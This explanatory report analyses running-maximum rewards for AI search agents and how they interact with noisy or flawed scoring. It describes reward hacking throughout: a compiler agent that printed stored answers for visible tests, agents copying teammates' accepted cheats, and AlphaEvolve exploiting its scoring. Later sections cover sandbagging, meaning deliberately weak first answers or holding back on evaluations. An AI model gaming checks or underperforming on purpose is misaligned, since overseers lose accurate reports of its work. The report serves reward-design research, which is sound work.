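Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the matrix-kernel task with parts of the method removed. The table gives the best kernel's time in each run, in microseconds on an H100. They measured these times with their own equipment, so the full method's result differs slightly from the official one above.

| Training objective | Every attempt starts afresh | Reuse of earlier solutions |
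|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Entropic, fixed β of 2 | – | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reuse had the largest effect. Even without training, it reduced the time by 61%. Switching from the average score to the entropic objective improved the time by 39% with reuse but only 1% without it. A simpler way of choosing what to reuse, which mostly picked the best solution so far, gave a time of 1,329.

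The results don't support using a risk-seeking objective alone for this kind of search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that an attempt from scratch can make only limited progress, while reuse lets improvements build on one another. The comparison covers one task, apparently with one run per version, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

### Expensive attempts and lost variety

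TTT-Discover relies on hundreds of quick attempts per step. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where each attempt is slow, such as designing a recommendation system that may take up to 20 minutes to train and test. With far fewer attempts to compare, the entropic objective was the least stable of the methods tested, because one or two unusually high scores dominated training. Training for max@k was steadier but lost variety too early. GRPO became unstable late in the search, when dividing by a very small standard deviation exaggerated tiny differences between scores.

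The paper's own method starts with ordinary credit, which compares each score with the group's average, and gradually shifts to max@k credit. It gave the best or joint-best final results on each of three tasks. On one, spreading work evenly across processors, it needed half as many attempts to match the same search run without training. In this setting, the right appetite for risk increased during the search.

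*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the entropic objective but adds a reward for exploration. As the language model writes, a second, smaller model predicts how the language model's internal state will change with each word or word fragment. The reward is larger where the prediction is poor, and it applies only where the language model departed from its most likely choice. The reward's weight declines during training.

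Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with TTT-Discover on six mathematical tasks and the gene-data task, using three model sizes and averaging over three runs. CURIO did better on five of the mathematical tasks at every size and tied on the sixth. Most gains were small. With the largest model, for example, the bound in Erdős's problem improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880. The biggest gain was on a matrix problem, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928 with the largest model but by only 3% to 4% with the two smaller ones.

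The comparison somewhat favours CURIO, because Feng and colleagues chose the weight of the exploration reward for most tasks from results on those same tasks. The highest weight they tried did worse than no exploration reward on some of those tasks. They also don't report how much results differed across the three runs. CURIO's programs were more varied, but only on a crude measure that compares length, number of lines and the characters used.

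A designer can also get variety by restarting the agent. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared long runs of AI agents with independent attempts at the same problem. If all attempts are independent, the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), so the side with twice as many attempts wins two times out of three. The agents revised their own work but weren't trained on the problem. They improved faster than this benchmark at first and more slowly later. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens (word fragments) between three runs beat both a single long run and ten short ones. By Liu and colleagues' ratings, the three runs would win about 82% of comparisons with the long run.

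### When average performance still matters

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that in discovery problems "we do not care about the average performance". This is right if the designer discards the policy afterwards, each attempt is harmless and the scoring is correct.

Even then, a low average matters if it means success is very rare. If policy B succeeded once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in five, it would need 916 attempts to overtake policy A under max@k. At 20 minutes of computing time per attempt, that is almost 13 days.

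*Attempts with side effects.* A failed kernel in an isolated test environment wastes only computing time. A failed attempt that changes a live database, damages a robot or uses up a scarce sample does further harm, which neither max@k nor the entropic objective includes unless the designer adds it to the score. Suppose every failure by policy B does harm c, measured on the same scale as the score. If the attempts all run at once, B is worse than a single attempt by A whenever c is above 0.037, however many attempts B makes. If they run one at a time and stop at the first success, B fails four times on average before succeeding, and it can remain the better choice up to a c of 0.1.

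The total harm depends on the average attempt, so the designer should count each attempt's harm against the reward. If the designer subtracts harm only inside the maximum, an attempt's harm is ignored whenever another attempt does better.

After deployment, a user who asks once and takes the answer gets 0.2 on average from policy B and 0.6 from policy A. Many attempts help only if someone can reliably pick out the best one. Software tests can often do this for code, but a person asking for medical advice can't check 32 different answers. Jiang and colleagues show that risk-seeking training doesn't have to lower average accuracy, but their model no longer solved some problems every time, which would matter to users who had come to rely on it.

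TTT-Discover trains only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and leaves the original model unchanged, which makes the policy easy to discard. After the search, the designer can keep the solution, delete the adapter and still offer users the original model.

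## Finding out whether the records are noise or scoring errors

A search for one good result also depends on correct scoring. Suppose every attempt is worth 100, but the scoring program occasionally reports 500 by mistake. The table shows how much these errors raise the average score and the expected best score.

| Share of evaluations with the error | Added to the average | Added to the best of 100 | Added to the best of 1,000 |
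|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 38 | 253 |
| 1% | 4 | 254 | 400 |
| 10% | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 400 |

If each evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistakenly returning a score of 500, the errors barely change the average, because the correct scores dilute them. But the best of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being a mistaken 500. Once an agent can produce the error every time, the average is as wrong as the maximum.

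### Earning reward from lucky scores

Random noise inflates the best score even when the scoring is right on average. Suppose an agent keeps resubmitting one unchanged solution, and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise. The expected best score exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise after 10 submissions, 2.51 after 100 and 3.24 after 1,000. If a kernel takes 1,200 microseconds and its timings have a standard deviation of 12 microseconds, the fastest of 100 timings will average about 1,170 microseconds.

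With a best-so-far reward, the agent receives this inflation as reward without improving anything. The second submission adds 0.56 standard deviations on average, the eleventh about 0.05 and the hundredth about 0.004. The gains therefore come mainly from the first few submissions, but if the mark resets with each episode, the agent can collect them again after each reset.

The agent can also gain by seeking noisier evaluations. Suppose its solution's true score is 2 points below the mark. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, another submission earns 0.008 points on average. If the standard deviation is 3, the average gain is 0.45 points. An agent that can choose how long to time a kernel, or how many test questions to use, therefore has a reason to choose the less reliable test. For example, reducing the number of randomly chosen questions from 256 to 16 makes the standard deviation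 of the noise four times as large.

Resubmitting an unchanged solution earns nothing if the scoring program always gives it the same score. But a small change to the solution can alter which test questions it gets right without making it better overall, so a search can still benefit from luck.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection.

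The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 separate questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, but only 1 to 5 points higher when the set had 256. On the banking task with 16 questions, the recorded score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate test did not improve.

In related runs, only 4% to 39% of new versions after the first rewrite were real improvements on the version they would have replaced. The rarer real improvements are, the more likely it is that a new record is due to luck.

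A lucky record is also harder for later improvements to beat. If the current version's score is 10 points too high, a version that is truly 3 points better will usually score lower. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it from other causes. In the one setting where they drew new test questions each round, the final result did not improve.

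A fixed procedure decided what to score in these experiments, so the results show how selection inflates a record, but not whether an agent would learn to repeat evaluations for reward.

### What one false record does

A lucky score usually falls when the program scores the same solution again. An exploit can produce the same false score every time.

In the earlier example, the agent starts at 100 and scores 120, 90, 115 and 130. If it finds a scoring flaw on the second step that gives it 500 instead of 90, it immediately earns 380. Its later scores of 115 and 130 then earn nothing, and neither would any other honest score below 500.

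If the mark resets with each episode, the agent can earn reward from the exploit every time, so training will make the exploit more likely. If the mark covers the whole training run, the agent earns that reward only once, but the false record stays until the designer removes it.

If the reward were the current score, the agent would gain reward from the exploit at every step. Using the running maximum limits how much reward the agent can get by repeating the exploit, but it also removes the reward for going back to solving the task without it.

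A scoring exploit can spread when a search reuses its best results. TTT-Discover, for example, chooses starting solutions partly by the best score reached from each one. It would start more attempts from a solution with a falsely high score, and many of those attempts would inherit the exploit.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents pass tests without producing software that works as specified. Its 30 tasks range from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check individual features, but not a second set that checks whether those features work together, as the written specification requires.

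The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer models may do better than those in the study.

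Selecting the highest score can favour an exploit, as happened in one search for a C compiler. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognized the visible test inputs and printed stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

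Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A large gap between the visible and hidden scores therefore shows that the visible score is misleading, but not that the agent was trying to exploit it.

The same paper includes an earlier study of 43 kernel-writing tasks. Agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, while a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with an exploit, meaning a visible improvement without a hidden one, rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of this rise may reflect the definition, because a kernel can't count as an exploit until it improves on the visible test.

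Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with language models, have had similar problems. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Another said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

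A separate AI agent checked experiments for known exploits before they started. It caught common ones, but others emerged during the search. The mathematicians also had trouble telling whether a high score came from a new strategy or a lucky configuration. The interviews show that the problem recurs, but Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often exploits occurred.

### Whether keeping the best makes exploitation worse

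Agents can exploit a flawed reward even when it has no running maximum. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world with extra rewards for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. When Metoyer added an action that let them collect the extra reward without these events, the agents' average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%.

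To find out what the running maximum adds, researchers have to compare it with another rule under the same scoring. Zhao and colleagues come close to this with two of their search methods, which both revise a program repeatedly in a single chain. Linear returns the last version, while Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score. A third method, AIDE, explores several branches and builds on the highest-scoring programs.

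The typical gap between visible and hidden scores grew late in the search under Linear and AIDE. It stayed flatter under Autoresearch but never reached zero. Keeping the best version can therefore limit the gap's growth, perhaps because the search can reject later changes that only add fixes for individual tests.

The effect depended on the coding agent:

- OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch.
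- Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three methods.
- OpenCode, an open-source agent that can use different models, had its largest gap under AIDE.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method mattered less than the model's ability.

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares two ways of treating the current best solution when scores contain random noise. A search can store the solution's score, so the record only rises, or score it again alongside each new candidate, which takes twice as many evaluations per step. In simulations with the same total number of evaluations, storing the score led to better solutions, even though the recorded scores were too high.

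In an exploratory run with a language model, storing the score gave no such advantage within 400 evaluations. The recorded score was higher than the true quality, and the gap was up to three times the gain from using a larger test sample. A running maximum can therefore make the record misleading without making the solution worse.

Neither study trained a policy on a best-so-far reward. A more direct test would train one group of agents on a best-so-far reward and an otherwise identical group on average score, with the same scoring flaw available to both. It would also vary how easily the agents can trigger the flaw because, based on the opening table, the two rewards should differ most when agents trigger it rarely and by accident.

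### Selection that came with less exploitation

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found less exploitation after repeated selection. The paper's system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI agent that does machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on hidden data than the best earlier agent's.

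The researchers then tested the agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model-training program that were not used in the selection. They counted a kernel as exploitative if it ran more than 2% faster by itself but lost more than half of its speed-up or crashed during training.

| Agent | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% |
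| Agent developed by human engineers | 39% |

In these results, more selection did not always lead to more exploitation. AIDE² also kept the best agent so far, but it scored agents on data they couldn't see. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on visible scores, so selecting on those scores could have led to a different result.

The evidence is limited, however, because the fall from 55% to 32% is about nine of the 38 combinations and the agents came from a single run. Srikanth and colleagues did not determine which rewrites caused the fall. In the final agent's code, every code-writing prompt included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score, and that reminder alone may have reduced exploitation.

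The rates also aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier kernel study, because that study counted a kernel only if the complete model did not speed up at all. The AIDE² study also counted kernels that kept some of their speed-up.

### Cheating copied from a shared record

Some systems let agents see one another's best results so that they can build on them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this also spreads cheating. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so they could pass it only by breaking the rules, but they could report the fault instead.

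When the main model in the study worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

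The result depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments did not use a best-so-far reward, but a shared board of records could spread exploits in the same way, especially if it shows the code behind each record.

### Checking a record

The designer should rescore the record solution several times with fresh randomness and leave the original score out of the average. With 16 independent rescorings, the average has a quarter of the noise of a single score. New random seeds are enough if the noise comes from the environment or the timing, but if it comes from the choice of test questions, the designer needs new questions.

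*Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes a search for good ways to combine small language models for programming. It reports that scores fell by 5–7% when averages of five runs replaced single results. The best system after this check did not come from the search run with the highest original score.

Metoyer shows why the designer should also rescore some solutions that did not set records. Metoyer searched for reward functions with two methods and retested the best three from each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of one method's finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18, as expected if luck had helped select them. But the other finalists' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.11, and the ranking reversed. The new random seeds may have made the tasks easier or harder, so the designer can't tell from a change in the record's score alone how much of it was luck.

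Choosing the best solution after rescoring can bring back the same bias. Metoyer's highest-scoring finalist averaged 0.63 in the retest but about 0.58 on the same tasks in a later test with new seeds. The winner from the other method stayed at about 0.59. A designer who chooses between solutions by rescoring them therefore needs another set of results to estimate how good the winner is.

**Comparing visible with hidden tests.** Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points, still too large to confirm a small improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

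The hidden tests should also cover uses that the visible ones leave out. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It had already passed a suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid. It passed 83.3% of the benchmark's hidden tests, and most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, a problem that more tests of valid code would have missed.

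The designer should log how many evaluations came before each record and how many of them tested the same solution. Comparing outputs as well as code can reveal a resubmission with only a variable name changed. If an agent earns much of its reward from unchanged solutions, it is probably benefiting from noise. The log should also include any test settings the agent controls, such as the number of questions or the length of a timing run.

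The number of submissions helps show whether a record is surprising. If 100 submissions of one solution produce a record 2.5 standard deviations above the solution's average score, luck is enough to explain it. A record 6 standard deviations above needs another explanation, such as a scoring flaw or noise that occasionally produces extreme values.

Run and step counts also matter when comparing search methods. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on five tasks with different numbers of runs and steps. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. A claim that one method found a better record should therefore include how many runs and steps each method had.

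The next table shows how to interpret the results of rescoring and hidden tests together.

| Fresh scores | Hidden tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower than the record | Show no improvement | A lucky score |
| Much lower than the record | Show some improvement | A real improvement that the record exaggerates |
| Close to the record | Show no improvement | A scoring flaw, or a solution that works only on the visible tests |
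| Close to the record | Show a similar improvement | A real improvement, at least for the uses that the hidden tests cover |

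## Finding out whether the agent gains by holding back

An agent can also submit worse results than it could achieve. Before training, a designer can check whether the reward encourages this by comparing the total reward for showing an improvement all at once with the total for showing the same improvement in parts.

### One large record or several small ones

Suppose an agent could raise its best score from 100 to 109 either immediately or by one point on each of nine steps. The table gives its total reward under six rules. The last column applies a discount factor of 0.9, counting from the first rise.

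| Reward for a rise of x | One rise of 9 | Nine rises of 1 | Nine rises of 1, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (plain best-so-far reward) | 9 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 1 (record bonus) | 1 | 9 | 6.1 |
| √x | 3 | 9 | 6.1 |
| x, but at most 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.1 |
| x as a percentage of the mark | 9 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| x² | 81 | 9 | 6.1 |

Under the plain best-so-far reward, the agent gains nothing by splitting the improvement into small steps, and with discounting it loses almost a third of its reward. Splitting brings nine times as much reward under a record bonus and three times as much under a square-root reward. Capping the reward also lets the agent get more by splitting any rise above the cap, so a designer who caps large rewards to keep training stable may give the agent a reason to sandbag.

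Squaring the rise encourages a different kind of holding back. Suppose an agent has a rise of 3 ready now and expects another 3 on the next step. Before discounting, it earns 9 + 9 = 18 by showing them separately and 36 by showing them together. Waiting is therefore better if the discount factor is above one third.

With milestone rewards, an agent gains nothing by splitting its progress into smaller steps if passing two milestones at once earns it both rewards. If it receives only the reward for the higher milestone, it collects more by stopping at each one.

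An agent rewarded for improving on its first score earns 10 if it scores 50 and then 60, but 40 if it holds back and scores 20 first. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because the first score earns no reward, so the agent loses nothing by lowering it.

### Discounting and deadlines

Discounting can't remove the incentive to split a rise under a record bonus either. A small first record earns the same bonus as a large one, and just as soon, so every later bonus is extra. Under the square-root rule, a low discount factor makes nine equal rises worse than one large rise, but an uneven split still earns more. With a factor of 0.5, a rise of 7 followed by a rise of 2 earns 3.35, compared with 3 for a single rise of 9.

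A deadline limits how many records the agent can set. Suppose it has four steps left and could raise its best score from 100 to 109. Under the square-root rule, it does best with four rises of 2.25, so it still reaches 109 by the end. Under a record bonus, any four records earn the same reward, so the agent can rise by 1 each time and finish at 104 without ever showing the remaining five points.

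Under the plain reward without discounting, the agent can put off showing an improvement until the last step without losing reward, but it earns nothing for improvements it hasn't shown by then. Discounting, or a chance that the episode ends early, gives it a reason to show them sooner.

### When good results bring harder targets

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes planners who base a firm's future targets partly on its current performance. The firm then has to weigh a higher reward today against harder targets later.

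Suppose a factory earns 1 for each unit above its target and loses 1 for each unit below, and next year's target is this year's output. An extra unit this year earns 1 but costs 1 next year. If the factory values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the extra unit is worth only 0.1, which may not cover the effort of making it.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyse a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is. The planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus per unit of output. The terms are generous enough for an unproductive firm to operate, so a productive firm makes a profit on them. If its output in the first period reveals its productivity, the planner can take that profit away by offering worse terms in the second. The productive firm may therefore produce less at first to look unproductive. To get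 it to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a higher bonus in the first period than would be best if there were only one period.

This result depends on the planner being free to change the terms. A best-so-far reward fixes in advance how the mark will rise, so the agent doesn't risk worse terms by revealing its ability. But the agent does face that risk if a designer responds to good results by raising the starting mark or making the task harder, or if a program adjusts the difficulty automatically.

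People respond to this incentive. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, and competition between firms or between workers nearly eliminated them.

In Braun and Roche's hedge fund model, the manager does best by beating the high-water mark often and by small amounts, because the performance fee comes out of the fund and leaves it below its new mark. With a 20% fee, a fund that rises from 100 to 110 drops to 108 and must gain another 1.9% to return to the mark. A fund that rises from 100 to 101 drops to 100.8 and must gain only 0.2%.

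However, ten rises of 1% would leave gaps adding up to about 2%, so this arithmetic alone doesn't favour small steps. In the model, the manager doesn't conceal any gains. He or she takes small steps by investing more cautiously near the high-water mark, especially when the performance fee is high. The result also depends on the manager having no fixed end date. Braun and Roche kept the conclusion in the version they published with Julio Riutort in 2024.

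Their data give it limited support. Among 6,267 funds between 1976 and 2013, those that beat their mark did so by 12.7% on average. The margin was smaller for funds that started closer to the mark, as the model predicts. But funds further below the mark also had more volatile returns, which could produce larger margins even if managers weren't trying to control the size of their records. The data also didn't show the predicted reduction in risk at funds with higher performance fees.

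The explanation based on the fee doesn't carry over to a learning agent, which is exactly at the mark after each record.

### Pole vaulters and record bonuses

Pole vaulting is a closer parallel to a record bonus. BBC Sport's *How much does Duplantis get for breaking world record?* (2025) reports that Armand Duplantis raises his record by only one centimetre at a time to maximize his prize money. His fourteenth record, in Tokyo, earned him £74,000. When Robinson asked him in *$50,000 per cm* (2024) whether the bonus crosses his mind when he attempts a record, Duplantis replied, "I'd be lying if I said it didn't".

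Pole vault rules make it easy to split one improvement into several records. Robinson explains that officials measure the length of a long jump but credit a pole vaulter only with the height of the bar. An athlete who clears a bar at 6.25 metres with room to spare can therefore save the extra height for a later record. A learning agent could do the same if it were able to submit a deliberately weakened version of a solution, such as a fast program with a delay added.

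Duplantis's small steps could also reflect the limits of his ability, because the next centimetre is the easiest record to set. He told Robinson that on some jumps he couldn't have gone a quarter of a centimetre higher. In August 2026 he cleared 6.21 metres and then failed twice at 6.32, one centimetre above his record (Associated Press, 2026, *Mondo Duplantis relishes win at lakeside pole vault event and just misses world record*).

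Holly Bradshaw, an Olympic bronze medallist, offers better evidence that Duplantis sometimes holds back. She told BBC Sport that he has sometimes cleared 6.10 metres and then stopped without attempting the record. She infers that those competitions offered no record bonus, though he could have had other reasons to stop.

### What a policy needs in order to learn this

To learn through training that smaller improvements earn more reward overall, an agent must be able to control how much it improves, and it must sometimes try a smaller improvement. It also needs some information about the mark, or it can't tell how small an improvement would still beat it. Finally, training must credit the smaller improvement with the reward that comes later.

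The last condition depends on where the mark is. Suppose each new high earns a bonus of 10, the mark is 100 and the agent could score 103. If an episode has three attempts, scores of 101, 102 and 103 earn 30, while scoring 103 on the first attempt earns 10. All the bonuses count towards the same total, so training favours small improvements.

Now suppose each episode has one attempt and the mark carries over. Scores of 101 and 103 both earn 10 in the first episode. The lower score makes two more bonuses possible, but standard training credits those to the attempts in later episodes, so the agent has no direct incentive to score 101 instead of 103.

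The difference would show up in a training process that compares whole policies over many episodes, since a policy that improves slowly keeps earning bonuses. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a similar problem in a simple simulation of content recommendation, where an algorithm can do better by changing which users it will see later. They found that meta-learning, in which an outer process trains the way an agent learns, can expose such incentives. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of actions, also failed some of their tests, so a designer shouldn't assume that only meta-learning creates the problem.

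The horizon can also be shorter than an episode. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model answers a question twice, and training in effect uses a discount factor of 0, so the model gets no credit for giving a worse first answer to make the second look better.

### Models that learned to give a bad first answer

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on a running maximum and checked whether they hold back. The nearest evidence comes from language models that answer twice and are rewarded for improving on their first answer.

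Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model sees the chart its code draws, or an error message, and then revises the code. They compared several rewards, including a bonus of 0.1 when the second answer scored higher than the first. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 in training, but the test scores in the table are out of 100.

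| Reward | First answers that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Second score plus bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Second score plus bonus plus half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to write very poor first answers and then correct them. This made it look much better at revising when judged only by the share of charts improved. The second answers were about as good as before, so the main harm to a user who waits for the second answer is a wasted first attempt.

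This bonus resembles a record bonus that can be won only once, where the agent's first answer sets the record to beat. Training also credited the whole reward to both answers, so the first answer received credit for the bonus it made possible.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour with a proportional reward. The models wrote short programs, and each answer's score was the share of tests it passed. When the reward was the second answer's score minus the first's, training often lowered the first answer's score.

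An incentive to hold back doesn't always make a model do so. Cho and colleagues settled on a reward equal to the second score minus half the first. A model that could pass 60% of the tests and then 80% would earn 0.5 under this rule, or 0.8 if it failed every test the first time. Yet one model's first answers improved during training, from 9% fully correct to 45%. A likely reason is that small models often repeat their first answer almost unchanged. When the two answers are identical, the reward is half their shared score, so training still favours better answers.

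The last row of the table for Tang and colleagues is similar. Lowering the first score by 0.01 would reduce the reward by 0.005 and could earn the 0.1 bonus, but the model rarely did so. It repeated its first answer in more than half of cases. Writing a slightly worse answer on purpose and then reliably improving on it may be harder to learn than writing code that doesn't run.

### Models that know the rule

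A language model could also decide to hold back without having learned to do so from reward. If it reads in its instructions that each new record earns a bonus, it can work out, as an athlete can, that raising the record in small steps earns more. It would have to care about the bonus, control its score, and remember what it has kept in reserve or have notes on it. With such notes, it could hold back across episodes even if training credits each episode separately.

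Evaluators have seen language models deliberately do badly on a test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of an ability. This shows a model can hold back because of something it has read, but these models did so to avoid a loss, not to earn more by setting a series of records.

### Signs in the logs

A long series of small records is weak evidence of sandbagging, because improvements usually shrink as a task gets harder. Studies of managers face a similar difficulty. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that earlier statistical tests can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

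A clearer sign is a gap between what the agent has already achieved and what it submits. If a coding agent measures a program at 1,200 microseconds in its own tests and then submits one that takes 1,300, the designer should find out why. The faster program may have given wrong results. If it was correct and the agent submits it only after collecting a reward for the slower one, the agent is probably sandbagging.

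## Correcting the reward and testing the correction

The easiest corrections change only the reward formula. Changing the episode's ending, the high-water mark or the scoring takes more work, but some faults can't be corrected without such changes.

### Changing the payment

If people will use the agent's final result as well as its best one, the reward should depend on both. The designer can subtract a fraction c of the shortfall that remains at the end, so that the total reward is

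(highest score − starting score) − c × (highest score − final score).

With c = 0, this is the plain best-so-far reward. With c = 1, the total is the final score minus the starting score, as with an ordinary score-change reward, which adds every rise and subtracts every fall.

In the earlier example, the safe action adds 1 to the score, and the risky one adds 5 with probability 0.3 and subtracts 5 otherwise. On the last step, if the score is at the mark, the charge lowers the value of the risky action from 1.5 to 1.5 − 3.5c. The safe action is worth 1, so the agent chooses it when c is above 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or one-seventh.

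One point below the mark, a charge of one-seventh is too small. The safe action earns nothing there, though it removes the shortfall, while the risky action is worth 1.2 − 4.2c, so the safe action is better only if c is above two-sevenths. A charge above two-sevenths also makes the safe action better at every other shortfall, however many steps are left, and gives an agent that can no longer set a new record a reason to limit its losses.

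The table compares several reward rules on the last step. Each cell gives the expected reward for the safe action, then the risky one, with the higher in bold.

| Payment rule | At the mark | One point below the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-so-far reward | 1.00 / **1.50** | 0 / **1.20** |
| Charge of 20% of the final shortfall | **1.00** / 0.80 | 0 / **0.36** |
| Charge of 30% | **1.00** / 0.45 | **0** / −0.06 |
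| Charge of 100% | **1.00** / −2.00 | **0** / −3.00 |
| Gains capped at 3 | **1.00** / 0.90 | 0 / **0.90** |
| Record bonus of 1 | **1.00** / 0.30 | 0 / **0.30** |

For other tasks, suppose the safe action gains a, and the risky one gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise. On the last step at the mark, the charge has to satisfy

c > (pG − a) / ((1 − p)L).

If the safe action leaves the score unchanged and the risky one is a fair bet, the right-hand side is 1. Any penalty below 100% still gives the agent a reason to gamble, so a partial penalty deters only gambles that are clearly worse than the safe action.

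The designer can also spread the penalty over the episode by giving a reward of (1 − c) × max(0, s − h) + c × (s − previous score) at each step. Without discounting, the total reward is the same. The agent learns sooner that a loss matters, but discounting exaggerates the penalty for a temporary loss, as it did under the official *Sonic* reward.

A fund manager's own stake in the fund works like this charge. Suppose a manager earns 20% of each rise above the mark, owns part of the fund, and cares only about average pay. Ignoring the fee's effect on the fund, the manager would refuse the last-step gamble if that stake were more than one-thirtieth of the fund (about 3.3%). This fits Aragon and Nanda's finding that poorly performing managers increased risk less when they had significant personal money in the fund.

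Capping single gains limits what the agent can earn from a lucky jump or scoring error. In the table, a cap of 3 stops the agent from gambling when its score is at the mark, but not when it is below. A cap also gives the agent a reason to split large improvements into smaller ones, unless the mark rises only by the amount rewarded. With that rule and a cap of 5, a rise of 9 earns 5 at first and the other 4 when the agent reaches the same score again. But the rule also lets an agent with a scoring exploit collect the rest of its reward by repeating the exploit.

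A record bonus gives the agent an incentive to split one improvement into several smaller ones. Making the reward proportional to the size of the record removes that incentive, but in this example it also gives the agent a reason to gamble at the mark, because larger records now bring more reward. A designer who replaces a record bonus with a proportional reward may therefore need to add a penalty for the shortfall at the same time.

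### Changing the ending

If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the designer can hide it from the agent by leaving the step count out of the observations and adding the estimated value of continuing when time runs out.

Another option is to end episodes at random. If episodes in the example end with probability 10% after each step, they still last ten steps on average, but the safe action is now better whatever the shortfall. The chance of ending has to stay low, because at 50% the agent gambles again when it is one point below the mark. Random endings also make episodes vary in length. At 10%, about a third of them finish within four steps, so the agent gets less practice with long ones.

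Some limits are real, such as a fixed budget of instrument time. If such a limit were hidden, the agent couldn't plan around it, so penalizing the shortfall is the better correction.

A failure rule deters a last-step gamble only if failure carries a penalty. If a shortfall of 5 ends the episode, the penalty must exceed 0.71 at the mark and 1.71 one point below it, the same thresholds as for the steady reward considered earlier. Too high a penalty also deters good risks. Suppose another action adds 5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise subtracts 5, for an average gain of 2. With a penalty of 10, this action is worth only 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 on the last step, so the agent chooses the safe action instead.

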